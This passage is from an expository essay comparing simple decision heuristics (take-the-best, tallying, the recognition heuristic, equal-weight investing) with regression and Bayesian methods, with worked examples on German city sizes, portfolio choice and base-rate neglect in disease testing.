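Under take-the-best, weaker cues can never override a better one. Giving the three cues weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adding them up would produce the same answers, since each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Essen would then score 4 and Bremen 3. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, call such weights non-compensatory. A linear rule whose weights fall off this steeply, and in the same order as the validities, can't do better than take-the-best. The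 paper reports such weights in four of the 20 data sets discussed below.

### A tie on the German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues and all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Among all 83, the exposition cue had a validity of 0.91, the soccer cue 0.87 and the capital cue 0.77. The weakest cue, whether a city had been in East Germany, was barely better than chance at 0.51.

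Gigerenzer and Goldstein used a computer to simulate people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew from none to all of the facts about those they recognised. Each simulated person answered a question about each of the 3,403 possible pairs. On average, take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent and tallying 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 facts per question, less than a third of those available. Even a version that tried the cues in random order was right 64.7 per cent of the time.

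The result was a tie, but the study did not test prediction, because regression calculated its weights from the populations of the same 83 cities it was tested on, and take-the-best was given the correct order of the cues. The study did show that a person could ignore most of the facts and lose almost no accuracy.

### Prediction on 20 data sets

A method fits data when it reproduces the answers it learned from, and predicts when it gives answers for new cases. Regression is designed to fit as closely as possible, but the closest fit does not necessarily predict best, as with the London temperatures.

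In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights could predict almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished colleagues told Dawes at conferences that these results were "impossible". The early comparisons were flawed because the researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other, but did not do the same with tallying.

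Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They used 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook, with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The questions included which of two houses cost more, which of two professors earned more, and which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages.

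| Method | Cues used per question | Fitting (% right) | Prediction (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |
| One cue, random order | 2.2 | 69 | 65 |

Regression fit the data best, but its accuracy fell nine points when it predicted new cases, while take-the-best and tallying each fell four. Take-the-best predicted more accurately than regression. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, the usual guess was that take-the-best would predict five to ten points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

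Take-the-best led by only three points and tallying by one. The researchers had also reduced numerical cues to two values, above or below the median, so regression could not use how much larger one house was than another. The results therefore don't show how regression would have done with the original numbers.

Some critics thought regression was too weak a comparison. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, compared take-the-best with three standard machine-learning methods. One, nearest neighbour, copies the answer from the most similar known case, and the other two build decision trees. The tasks concerned city populations, house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best was the most accurate method at most sample sizes in all four tasks. An earlier study by Nick Chater and colleagues had found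 that more complex methods overtook take-the-best on the city task once they had learned from more than 40 per cent of the cities. But that study also tested the methods on cities they had already learned from. When Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best stayed ahead.

Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey had already tried two Bayesian methods on the 20 data sets in 1999. The simpler one, naive Bayes, assumes that the cues are independent of each other once the right answer is known. The other, a Bayesian network, estimates which cues depend on which, and took days of computing. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best, which a person can apply in seconds, was on average less accurate than both, though within three percentage points of the network, the more accurate of the two.

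### How one more city can make a rule worse

The five-city table can also show why regression loses so much accuracy on new cases. For each pair, a cue has the value 1 if it favours the first city, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. The outcome is 1 if the first city is larger and −1 if the second is. Regression then gives the exposition cue a weight of 1. It gives the soccer and capital cues 0.3 each, because they mostly agree and it splits the weight between them. With these weights, regression also gets all ten pairs right.

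Now add a sixth city from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data. Hannover has 513,010 inhabitants, so it is smaller than the other five, but it is an exposition site and a state capital. It has no top-league team. The weights and validities change a great deal:

| Cue | Validity, five cities | Validity, six cities | Regression weight, five cities | Regression weight, six cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition site | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
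| Soccer team | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| State capital | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.3 | −0.42 |

Adding the sixth city made both methods worse. Someone who learned take-the-best from these six cities would check the soccer cue first and wrongly choose Bremen over Essen as the larger city. Regression would now rate the two equal. Both methods would also treat being a state capital as a sign of a smaller city. Among all 83 cities, the exposition cue is the best of the three and state capitals tend to be larger, as the first five cities suggested.

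This sensitivity to the particular sample is called variance. If a person decides beforehand that all three features are signs of a larger city, tallying has no variance, because the person estimates nothing from the sample. But tallying then gives the wrong answer about Essen and Bremen however much data the person collects.

Take-the-best needs data to put the cues in order, but it keeps variance down by estimating each cue's validity separately. A more thorough version would recalculate the validities after each step, using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. In the five-city table, the exposition cue leaves four pairs undecided, and the soccer cue distinguishes three of them. The thorough version would therefore estimate the soccer cue's validity from three pairs instead of six. Recalculating accounts for overlap between cues but makes the estimates less reliable.

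This thorough version fits known data better than ordinary take-the-best but predicted worse in the city task. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared the two in artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. Ordinary take-the-best did better in one, and the thorough version did better in the other, even though ordinary take-the-best had no bias there. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both environments.

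Variance falls as the sample grows, so the advantage of a simple rule should disappear with enough data. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed the house-price data and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work suggesting that tallying does well when there are no more than ten objects per cue, the cues overlap, and the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that when there are very few cues relative to the number of objects, take-the-best is usually more accurate than tallying, because errors have little chance to cancel out across so few cues. Tallying catches up as more cues become available.

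### Tallying as a very strong prior

Parpart and colleagues argue that regression did badly because it had no prior. A Bayesian with a suitable prior would use all the data without giving any of it too much weight.

They start from ridge regression, a standard way of making regression less sensitive to the sample. Let y be the list of outcomes, X the table of cue codes and w the list of weights. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖², as small as possible. Ridge regression instead minimises

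‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and θ sets how heavily to penalise large ones. With a single cue, the solution is

w = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + θ).

The soccer cue was right five times and wrong once, so its weight would be 4/6 (0.67) with no penalty and 4/12 (0.33) with θ = 6.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Suppose that before seeing any data, a Bayesian thinks each weight comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance η², and that outcomes scatter around their predicted values with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior probability of a set of weights is

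−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ² − ‖w‖² / 2η².

Multiplying this by −2σ² gives the ridge formula with θ = σ²/η². The ridge weights are therefore the most probable weights under that prior. A small η means a strong prior, because the Bayesian is then confident that all the weights are close to 0.

Making this prior stronger does not quite produce tallying, because the cues' relative weights still depend on the data. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards 0, but they remain proportional to the number of times each cue was right minus the number of times it was wrong. With the five cities, the weights would be in the ratio 6 : 4 : 2.

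To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the Bayesian already knows which way each cue points. The prior for each weight is therefore half of a bell curve, with no probability on the wrong side of 0. They call this the half-ridge model. Its weights become equal as η approaches 0.

Each weight can be written as w = ηu, where u measures the weight in units of the prior's width. The prior for u is half of a standard bell curve for every value of η. The data depend on Xw, which equals ηXu, so when η is tiny, all plausible values of u predict almost the same outcomes and the data can't distinguish between them. The posterior for u is therefore the same as its prior, with a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80, for every cue. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which object scores higher, so the Bayesian chooses the same object as someone who counts the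 cues.

The cue weights become equal gradually as η falls and the prior strengthens. Suppose two unrelated cues each distinguish six pairs, one is right six times and the other four times, and σ² is 1. The average posterior weight of the better cue is then about 2.0 times that of the worse one when η = 1, 1.2 times when η = 0.1, and 1.02 times when η = 0.01. At the other extreme, a very weak prior turns the model into a form of regression in which every weight must have the right sign.

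Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of prior strengths on the 20 data sets. An intermediate strength predicted best on every data set and at every training sample size. The regression end of the range also predicted better than the tallying end, the opposite of the result in the earlier contest.

Parpart and colleagues attribute the reversal to whether the methods had to learn the directions of the cues. In the earlier contest, each method had to learn from the sample which way a cue pointed, and regression could get this wrong, as it did with state capitals after Hannover joined the table. In this one, the directions were given. When they made the methods learn the directions again, the simple rules regained their advantage over regression. Tallying therefore seems to succeed partly because it avoids mistakes about direction. People can often avoid such mistakes without data, because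 they know from common sense that a city with a top soccer team is probably large.

### Take-the-best as a prior about overlapping cues

Parpart and colleagues needed a different prior for take-the-best. Both simple rules ignore how cues overlap, so the researchers built a Bayesian model in which a stronger prior reduces the influence of overlap without changing what each cue indicates by itself.

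The model makes one copy of the outcome for each cue. With three cues there are three identical copies and nine weights, since every cue helps to predict every copy. Three are direct weights, which link each cue to its own copy. The other six are cross-weights, which link each cue to the other cues' copies. The prior pulls only the cross-weights towards 0.

If the prior is extremely weak, all three copies get the ordinary regression weights, and all three give the same answer. If it is extremely strong, the cross-weights vanish, and each cue predicts its own copy alone. Its weight is then

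(right − wrong) / (right + wrong) = 2 × validity − 1.

For the five cities, this gives 1 for the exposition cue, 0.67 for soccer and 0.33 for state capitals. Between Essen and Bremen, the exposition cue favours Essen and the other two favour Bremen, so the predictions are 1, −0.67 and −0.33. Following the prediction with the largest absolute value gives Essen. This is take-the-best, because that prediction always comes from the most valid cue that distinguishes the two objects. Tallying counts the signs instead, which gives Bremen.

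So a single range of Bayesian models has regression at one end and either simple rule at the other, depending on how one turns the predictions into a choice. Parpart and colleagues again found that an intermediate prior did best on all 20 data sets. They conclude that the simple rules do well because they resemble a reasonable prior, and that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. (Whether this makes the rules themselves Bayesian is a separate question.)

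### Knowing how strong the prior should be

The simulations do not show how a person would find the right prior. Parpart and colleagues plotted each prior's accuracy on the test questions, so they learned which strength worked best only after scoring the answers. Someone making real predictions must choose the strength beforehand. If the prior is too weak, the predictions will vary too much with the sample, and if it is too strong, they will miss useful patterns in the data.

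With plenty of data, a person can set some aside and check which prior predicts it best. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, acknowledge that this may be impossible when data are scarce. This is a weakness in the Bayesian reply, because simple rules have their advantage when data are scarce, since they have nothing that could be adjusted badly.

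Users of simple rules have a similar problem, however, because they must choose between take-the-best and tallying, and neither is best everywhere. People can learn which rule to use from experience. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. For one group, take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time, and for the other, a weighted sum of all the cues did. Once participants began receiving feedback, the first group's choices came to agree with take-the-best more often and the second group's less often. A Bayesian could use the same feedback to learn how strong a prior should be. Parpart and colleagues add that if the model is correct, the best strength does not depend on the sample size, so what is learned from well-studied problems could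 apply to similar problems with little data.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a way to make a poor choice less costly. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards 0, which amounts to expecting that no cue is of any use. They pulled the weights towards those of a simple rule instead, by minimising

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ holds the weights given by the simple rule. In the five-city example, the best-fitting equal weights are 0.46 each. A tallying prior would therefore move the regression weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 towards 0.46, and a larger θ would move them further.

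Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this on the 20 data sets, using 50 training pairs at a time. Ridge regression predicted worse when the penalty was very strong, but the models based on take-the-best or tallying did well at every strength. A model that pulled the weights towards shuffled regression weights did not, so a non-zero target was not enough on its own. The method uses the same data twice, first to set the prior and then to fit the weights, and they warn that this could make it overconfident. But the method largely answers the objection about prior strength, because a person who trusts the prior too much still ends up with a sensible simple rule.

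Another approach keeps the structure of take-the-best and uses Bayes' rule to learn the order and directions of the cues. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, gave equal prior probability to every order and every combination of directions. Three cues have 6 orders and 8 combinations of directions, which makes 48 versions of the rule, and nine cues have more than 185 million. The model allows each version to be wrong at some rate, calculates how probable each version is given the data, and averages their predictions. On four data sets it did about as well as ordinary take-the-best or better. It did better than logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, on three of them. On the fourth, about the fuel consumption of cars, logistic regression did better at every sample size except the smallest.

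*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) considers an agent that does not know how reliable its cues are, and proves that under certain conditions it should stop after a few of them and give the same answers as take-the-best. The proof assumes that each further cue carries a penalty, because it commits the agent more firmly to a view of its own reliability. For an agent that cares only about accuracy and has the right model, another cue without that penalty can't reduce expected accuracy, so the result gives no reason to think that take-the-best is more accurate than ideal Bayesian reasoning.

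### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar choice when they divide money among several assets. The simplest policy, the 1/N rule, is to put an equal share into each. Like tallying, it ignores any estimated differences between the options.

The standard alternative, mean-variance optimisation, divides money among assets to get the best balance between average return and risk. For 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how pairs of assets move together. These estimates can be poor even with years of data. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an average estimated from ten years of records has a standard error of about 0.46 points a month, or 5.5 points a year.

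DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models on seven data sets, using returns the models had not seen to judge performance. Some of the models were Bayesian, including one that pulled the estimated average returns towards a common value. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the risky portfolio, and how much trading each model required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the 1/N rule. In simulations based on the US stock market, the standard model and its extensions needed about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform the 1/N rule with 25 assets.

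These results are evidence against the particular Bayesian models tested, whose priors and assumptions may not have suited the market. They do not show that a Bayesian with the right prior would do worse than the 1/N rule. That rule corresponds to an extreme prior. An investor who was certain that all the assets had the same average return and variance, and that every pair was equally correlated, would have no reason to put more money into one than another.

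Critics questioned the choice of data. The assets in the study were mostly portfolios of many stocks, which are less risky than single stocks, so an investor loses less by dividing money equally among them, as DeMiguel and colleagues themselves pointed out. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the outcome depends on how much the assets differ in average return and variance. Bowei Li argued that a comparison on a few data sets can favour either side by chance, and proposed testing the 1/N rule against 13 supposedly better rules on many data sets.

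Some economists have since found that optimised portfolios often do better than equal shares if one estimates risk with a more sophisticated model. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal shares were still hard to beat.

*Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) recommends a middle course, which is to use each asset's variance but ignore the covariances. The investor then puts less money into riskier assets without estimating how every pair moves together. With 25 assets, the investor estimates 25 variances and none of the 300 covariances. Similarly, take-the-best uses the validity of each cue but ignores how the cues overlap.

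## Choosing the object whose name is familiar

In its original form, take-the-best began with a step that requires no facts about either city. A person who has heard of only one infers that it is the larger. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, studied this step as a rule of its own, the recognition heuristic. It works wherever people are more likely to have heard of objects that rank higher. Surprisingly, with this rule someone who has heard of half the cities in a country can score higher on a quiz about their sizes than someone who has heard of them all. In experiments this effect has been small and often absent. A Bayesian who treats an unfamiliar name as evidence would not suffer from it.

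### How knowing fewer cities can raise a score

Suppose a quiz covers N cities and asks which is larger in every possible pair. A person who has heard of n of them answers in one of three ways:

- In n(N − n) pairs the person has heard of only one city and chooses it. The share of these answers that are right is the recognition validity, α.
- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs the person has heard of both cities and relies on whatever else they know. The share right is the knowledge validity, β.
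- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs the person has heard of neither city and guesses, which is right half the time.

Adding up the right answers and dividing by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, gives the expected score:

f(n) = [2n(N − n)α + n(n − 1)β + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2] / [N(N − 1)].

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who take a quiz on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them, the middle sister has overheard the names of 50 at her parents' parties, and the eldest has learned all 100 names by studying. Recognition validity is 0.8 and knowledge validity is 0.6.

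| Cities recognised | Pairs with one familiar city | Pairs with two | Pairs with none | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 190 | 3,160 | 60.1% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1,770 | 780 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 60.0% |

The middle sister gets about 68 per cent right and the eldest 60 per cent. The eldest can never use the heuristic because she recognises every name. Even someone who had heard of only 20 cities would do as well as she does.

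Suppose a person has heard of every city but one. The unfamiliar city appears in N − 1 pairs, and the person gets a share α of them right. After learning its name, the person gets a share β of them right instead, so the score falls if α > β. If α and β stay the same however many cities a person knows, and β is no worse than guessing, knowing less can help only if α > β. Otherwise the score, which is an average of α, β and ½, can't exceed β, the score of someone who knows every name.

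The predicted gain is usually modest. *Recognition-based inference* (Pachur, 2010) reports that with validities of 0.8 and 0.7, the best possible score is only 2.6 points above the score with full recognition. *The less-is-more effect* (Katsikopoulos, 2010) varied both validities between 0.55 and 1 and found that where the person who knew less did better, the average lead was about two points.

### The city quizzes

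Researchers discovered the effect by accident. Ulrich Hoffrage, then a doctoral student, needed an easy and a hard set of questions, so he quizzed German students about German and American cities. They scored slightly higher on the American ones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall in *The recognition heuristic* that this ruined the experiment and that their group spent days trying to explain it.

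Goldstein and Gigerenzer later asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, and so did all the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. In 2009 the BBC asked radio listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, and 82 per cent in London correctly said Detroit, compared with 65 per cent in New York. Each result comes from a single question, and a question in which the famous city is the larger one favours people who have heard only of that city.

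A fairer test used 100 random pairs from the 22 largest cities in each country. The 52 University of Chicago students who took it averaged 71.1 per cent on American cities and 71.4 per cent on German ones, although they had heard of only about 12 of the German cities. The tie is surprising because anyone who knew the five largest American cities in order and guessed the rest would get 71 per cent on the American quiz. But the German quiz may have been easier for other reasons, such as larger gaps between the cities' populations.

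Goldstein and Gigerenzer also tried to produce the effect within the same people. Sixteen residents of Munich took quizzes on American cities once a week for four weeks, so that names they had not known gradually became familiar. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent. In the last week, they chose a city they knew only from the experiment over one they had known before 17.2 per cent of the time, up from 9.6 per cent. But this new familiarity was hardly knowledge, because a city's appearance in a psychologist's quiz is weak evidence of its size.

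Recognition can also be useful without a less-is-more effect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a study in which Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings ranked the players at Wimbledon in 2004 by how many German amateur players had heard of them. This ranking picked the winner in 72 per cent of matches, compared with 69 per cent for the official seeding.

### Do people set other knowledge aside?

According to the heuristic, someone who has heard of only one of two cities will choose it, whatever else they know about it. In the first experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 22 students chose the familiar city in 90 per cent of such pairs. But they may have used other knowledge, because what people know about a familiar city often also suggests that it is large.

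So the researchers taught another 21 students information that counted against choosing some familiar cities. The students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a top-league soccer team, and that a city with a team is larger than one without in 78 per cent of pairs. They also learned that four cities they had probably heard of have no team. When one of these four was paired with an unfamiliar city, the students still chose the familiar one in 273 of 296 cases, or 92 per cent.

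Yet a Bayesian could well have made the same choices. From what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. If it had one, it was larger with probability 0.78, and if not, the soccer cue did not help. Taken alone, the cue therefore gave the unfamiliar city a probability of

(5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.5 ≈ 0.56,

which is odds of about 1.3 to 1. Recognition validity among Chicago students was about 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the familiar city. If the two clues err independently, the combined odds are 4/1.3, or about 3 to 1, for the familiar city. The students may have ignored the soccer cue, or they may have weighed it and found it too weak.

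Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth used a stronger cue, teaching German participants which American cities have an international airport. The participants chose a familiar city over an unfamiliar one 98 per cent of the time when they knew the familiar city had an airport, 95 per cent when they had no information, and 82 per cent when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at the individual answers and found that most participants chose the familiar city almost every time, even when it had no airport, while the rest appeared to guess or to use some other strategy. Both findings can be true, since some people responded to the cue and many did not.

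People also seem to judge whether recognition is relevant. In a study by Rüdiger Pohl, participants chose the familiar Swiss city 89 per cent of the time when the question was about population, but only 54 per cent when it was about distance from the centre of Switzerland, which recognition does not predict. Daniel Oppenheimer paired invented cities with real places famous for something other than size, such as Chernobyl, and people chose the real place less than half the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that the heuristic was never meant for invented cities, because no one can calculate a recognition validity for them.

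### Searching for the effect in people's scores

If knowing less helps, people who have heard of a moderate number of cities should score higher than people who have heard of nearly all of them. Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, tested this with 225 students and cities in four countries. Students who had heard of only one city in a pair were ten times as likely to choose it as the other, and those choices were right 74 per cent of the time. When they had heard of both cities, they were right 64 per cent of the time, so the condition for a less-is-more effect seemed to hold.

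But students who knew a middling number of cities did not score highest. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of cities a student knew, and the data supported a straight line at least 15 times as strongly as a curve with a peak in the middle. Lee found that recognition validity also varied with the number of cities a student knew. Choosing the familiar city was right about 90 per cent of the time for students who knew very few or almost all of the cities, but only 60 to 70 per cent of the time for those in between, who could use recognition most. Recognition was more reliable at the extremes because people who know a few cities tend to know the largest, and people who know nearly all of them are missing only some of the smallest.

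Pachur examined ten data sets, on subjects from islands to ice hockey players, in which recognition was on average more accurate than knowledge. Some but not all showed signs of a less-is-more effect. In nine of the ten, people who had heard of more objects tended to know more about them, and Pachur's simulations showed that this shrinks or removes the effect. Studies of groups provide some evidence for the effect. Torsten Reimer and Katsikopoulos compared seven pairs of three-person groups answering questions about American cities, and in five pairs the group that had heard of fewer cities did better, by an average of four points.

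*When less is more in the recognition heuristic* (Smithson, 2010) shows that knowing less can lead to more correct choices even when α is smaller than β. In one example, a person has heard of six objects out of ten and knows one further cue about those six. Recognition is right in 17 of the 24 pairs where only one object is familiar (α = 0.71), and the cue is right in 14 of the 15 pairs where both are (β = 0.93). If the person also guesses right in three of the remaining six pairs, they get 34 of 45 right. Someone who knows the cue for all ten objects gets only 30 right.

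This happens because the cue is much less reliable outside the six familiar objects. In the 24 pairs where recognition is right 17 times, the cue would be right only 14 times. Smithson argues for comparing recognition and knowledge on the same pairs. Lee's figures of 74 and 64 per cent come from different pairs, and a pair with one obscure city is probably easier because the cities are likely to differ more in size. A student who learned the obscure city's name and a few facts about it might have got those questions right as well.

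### Knowing less and ignoring what one knows

The sisters show that a person who knows less can score higher, but not that people can become more accurate by ignoring something they know. The middle sister does better than the eldest without ignoring anything. She has a clue that the eldest lacks, which is that she can tell which names come up at parties.

Suppose the eldest remembers which 50 names she had overheard before she began to study. She can then choose the overheard city in the 2,500 pairs that contain exactly one, and use her other knowledge in the remaining 2,450. If that knowledge is still right 60 per cent of the time, her score is

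(2,500 × 0.8 + 2,450 × 0.6) / 4,950 ≈ 70 per cent,

two points more than her sister's. Studying lowered her score only because she stopped using the earlier clue.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer's computer simulation had the same limitation. The program learned the names of 83 German cities in order of how well Chicago students knew them, and used take-the-best with up to nine cues. Even with all nine cues, it scored lower when it knew every city than it had at 24 earlier stages. It did not record the order in which it learned the names, although Smithson notes that this order is another cue.

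Whether ignoring knowledge helps depends on how reliable that knowledge is. Suppose that recognition is right 80 per cent of the time, other knowledge about the same pairs is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of recognition. A Bayesian would follow recognition every time, so someone who ignored the other knowledge would be just as accurate. If the other knowledge were right 90 per cent of the time, someone who ignored it would score 80 per cent instead of 90.

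Ignoring knowledge can improve accuracy when a person has little data for estimating how much weight that knowledge deserves. In *Why recognition is rational*, Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010) asked which fixed weights minimize the largest possible expected error. If recognition is correlated with all the other cues, and those are only weakly correlated with each other, recognition should get the largest weight. In their example with five other cues, recognition gets 0.57 and each of the others 0.37. This supports relying heavily on recognition, but the other cues can together outweigh it.

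### An unfamiliar name as evidence

A Bayesian would treat not having heard of a city as data. Suppose that in any pair, a person has a 2/3 chance of having heard of the larger city and, independently, a 1/3 chance of having heard of the smaller one. The chance of having heard of only the larger city is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance of having heard of only the smaller is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If just one name is familiar, the odds are 4 to 1 that it belongs to the larger city, a probability of 0.8. The Bayesian makes the same choice as someone using the heuristic, but also knows how likely it is to be right.

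Learning more can't lower such an agent's expected accuracy, because the agent could always give the answer it would have given before. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accept that more information never hurts under Bayes' rule when fitting known data, but say that this need not hold for prediction. They are right about models whose weights come from a small sample. If the prior and the model are correct, though, more information doesn't lower expected accuracy in prediction either. A Bayesian can still lose to someone who knows less but has a different clue, as the eldest sister would if she had forgotten which names she had overheard.

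To use recognition in this way, the agent must know how names reach people. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each German city. The number of articles correlated at 0.70 with the city's population and at 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. Recognition correlated at only 0.60 with population, partly because some large cities, such as Essen and Dortmund, get little coverage. An agent that knew the article counts could therefore predict population better than one that knew only which names were familiar, and could still use the counts after it had heard of every city.

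It would also need to know why a name is familiar. Chernobyl is famous for a nuclear accident, so having heard of it is little help in judging its population. The people in Munich would have needed to remember which names they had come across only in the laboratory. The choice of questions also matters. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that some people in their audiences outside the United States chose Milwaukee over Detroit without ever having heard of Milwaukee, because they suspected a trick question.

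Someone using the heuristic also needs some of this knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think people first check whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question, though they acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how this check works. The check requires less knowledge than the full Bayesian calculation, because a person needs to know only that familiar cities tend to be larger, not how much larger or how often.

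## Giving base rates too little weight

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the individual case, such as the share of people who have a disease. Bayes' rule uses it as the prior. Many psychology experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's with descriptions of engineers and lawyers, have found that people give the base rate less weight than the rule requires, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The main defence of this neglect is that people seldom know a base rate exactly, and Bayes' rule can turn a small error in it into a large error in the answer. A cruder way of combining the numbers may then be at least as accurate as applying the rule. But this comparison applies the rule as if the base rate were certain, and an ideal Bayesian would take the uncertainty into account.

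### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose 2 per cent of people have a disease. A test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it (the hit rate) and for 10 per cent of those who don't (the false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 16 of them test positive. Of the 980 healthy people, 98 also test positive. So 16 of the 114 positive results, or 14 per cent, come from people with the disease.

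Most people guess much higher. *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011) discusses a similar problem in which the right answer is 20 per cent, but people's answers are often closer to the hit rate of 96 per cent. With the test above, a person who repeated the hit rate would be correct if a third of the population had the disease. When 2 per cent have it, that answer is wrong by 66 percentage points.

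Now suppose that nobody knows the base rate, and a doctor estimates it by examining 20 people. If b is the estimate, the exact rule gives

0.8b / [0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)].

When the true rate is 2 per cent, about 67 per cent of such samples contain no cases, 27 per cent contain one and 5 per cent contain two. The doctor would then estimate the base rate at 0, 5 or 10 per cent, and the formula would give a patient who tests positive a 0, 30 or 47 per cent chance of being ill. In most samples, then, the doctor would conclude that such a patient can't be ill. Near the true rate, an error of one percentage point in b produces an error of about six points in the answer.

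### Adding where the rule multiplies

When probabilities are expressed as odds, Bayes' rule takes a single multiplication. Before the test, the odds of disease are 2 to 98. A positive result is eight times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is not, so the odds become 16 to 98, which is again a probability of 14 per cent. In 2009 the psychologists Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman argued that people rarely multiply like this, and instead give each number a weight and add up the results.

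Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, attributes the underweighting of base rates to the limits of working memory. People consider one number at a time, and each number shifts their estimate by an amount that does not depend on the earlier ones. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that doubles the odds should raise a probability of 50 per cent by 17 points, but a probability of 91 per cent by only four. Someone who makes the same shift in both cases will respond to the base rate, but not by enough.

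The 2009 argument was also about accuracy. Juslin says that when people work from noisy inputs such as small samples, adding is often as accurate as following probability theory, and that this may be why the mind evolved with so little feel for the proper rule. So for base rates, the claim is mostly that adding matches probability theory rather than beating it.

Researchers have made a stronger claim about estimating the probability that two things are both true (a conjunction). Here the additive rule averages the two probabilities, giving more weight to the smaller one. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) describes simulations that applied this rule to noisy samples. At every noise level, the rule's answers correlated best with the true probabilities when the smaller probability had a weight of 0.80. According to *Configurative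 Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* (Sundh and Denrell), when the two probabilities are known only approximately, their weighted average correlates better with the truth than their product does.

Correlation does not penalise answers that are consistently too high, though, so a rule can rank conjunctions well and still overstate nearly all of them. For independent events with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.26, but the probability that both occur is 0.09.

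### Which Bayesian loses

The rule that was less accurate than averaging multiplied two uncertain probabilities without allowing for their uncertainty. Sundh and Denrell compared averaging with the optimal Bayesian estimate, which does allow for it. Plotted against the two observed probabilities, this estimate forms a curved surface that two flat planes can approximate. The weighted average also forms two planes, one for when the first probability is smaller and one for when the second is, so with suitable weights it comes close to the optimal estimate. Sundh and Denrell conclude that averaging does well because its weights are suitable, and that a trade-off between bias and variance can't fully explain its accuracy.

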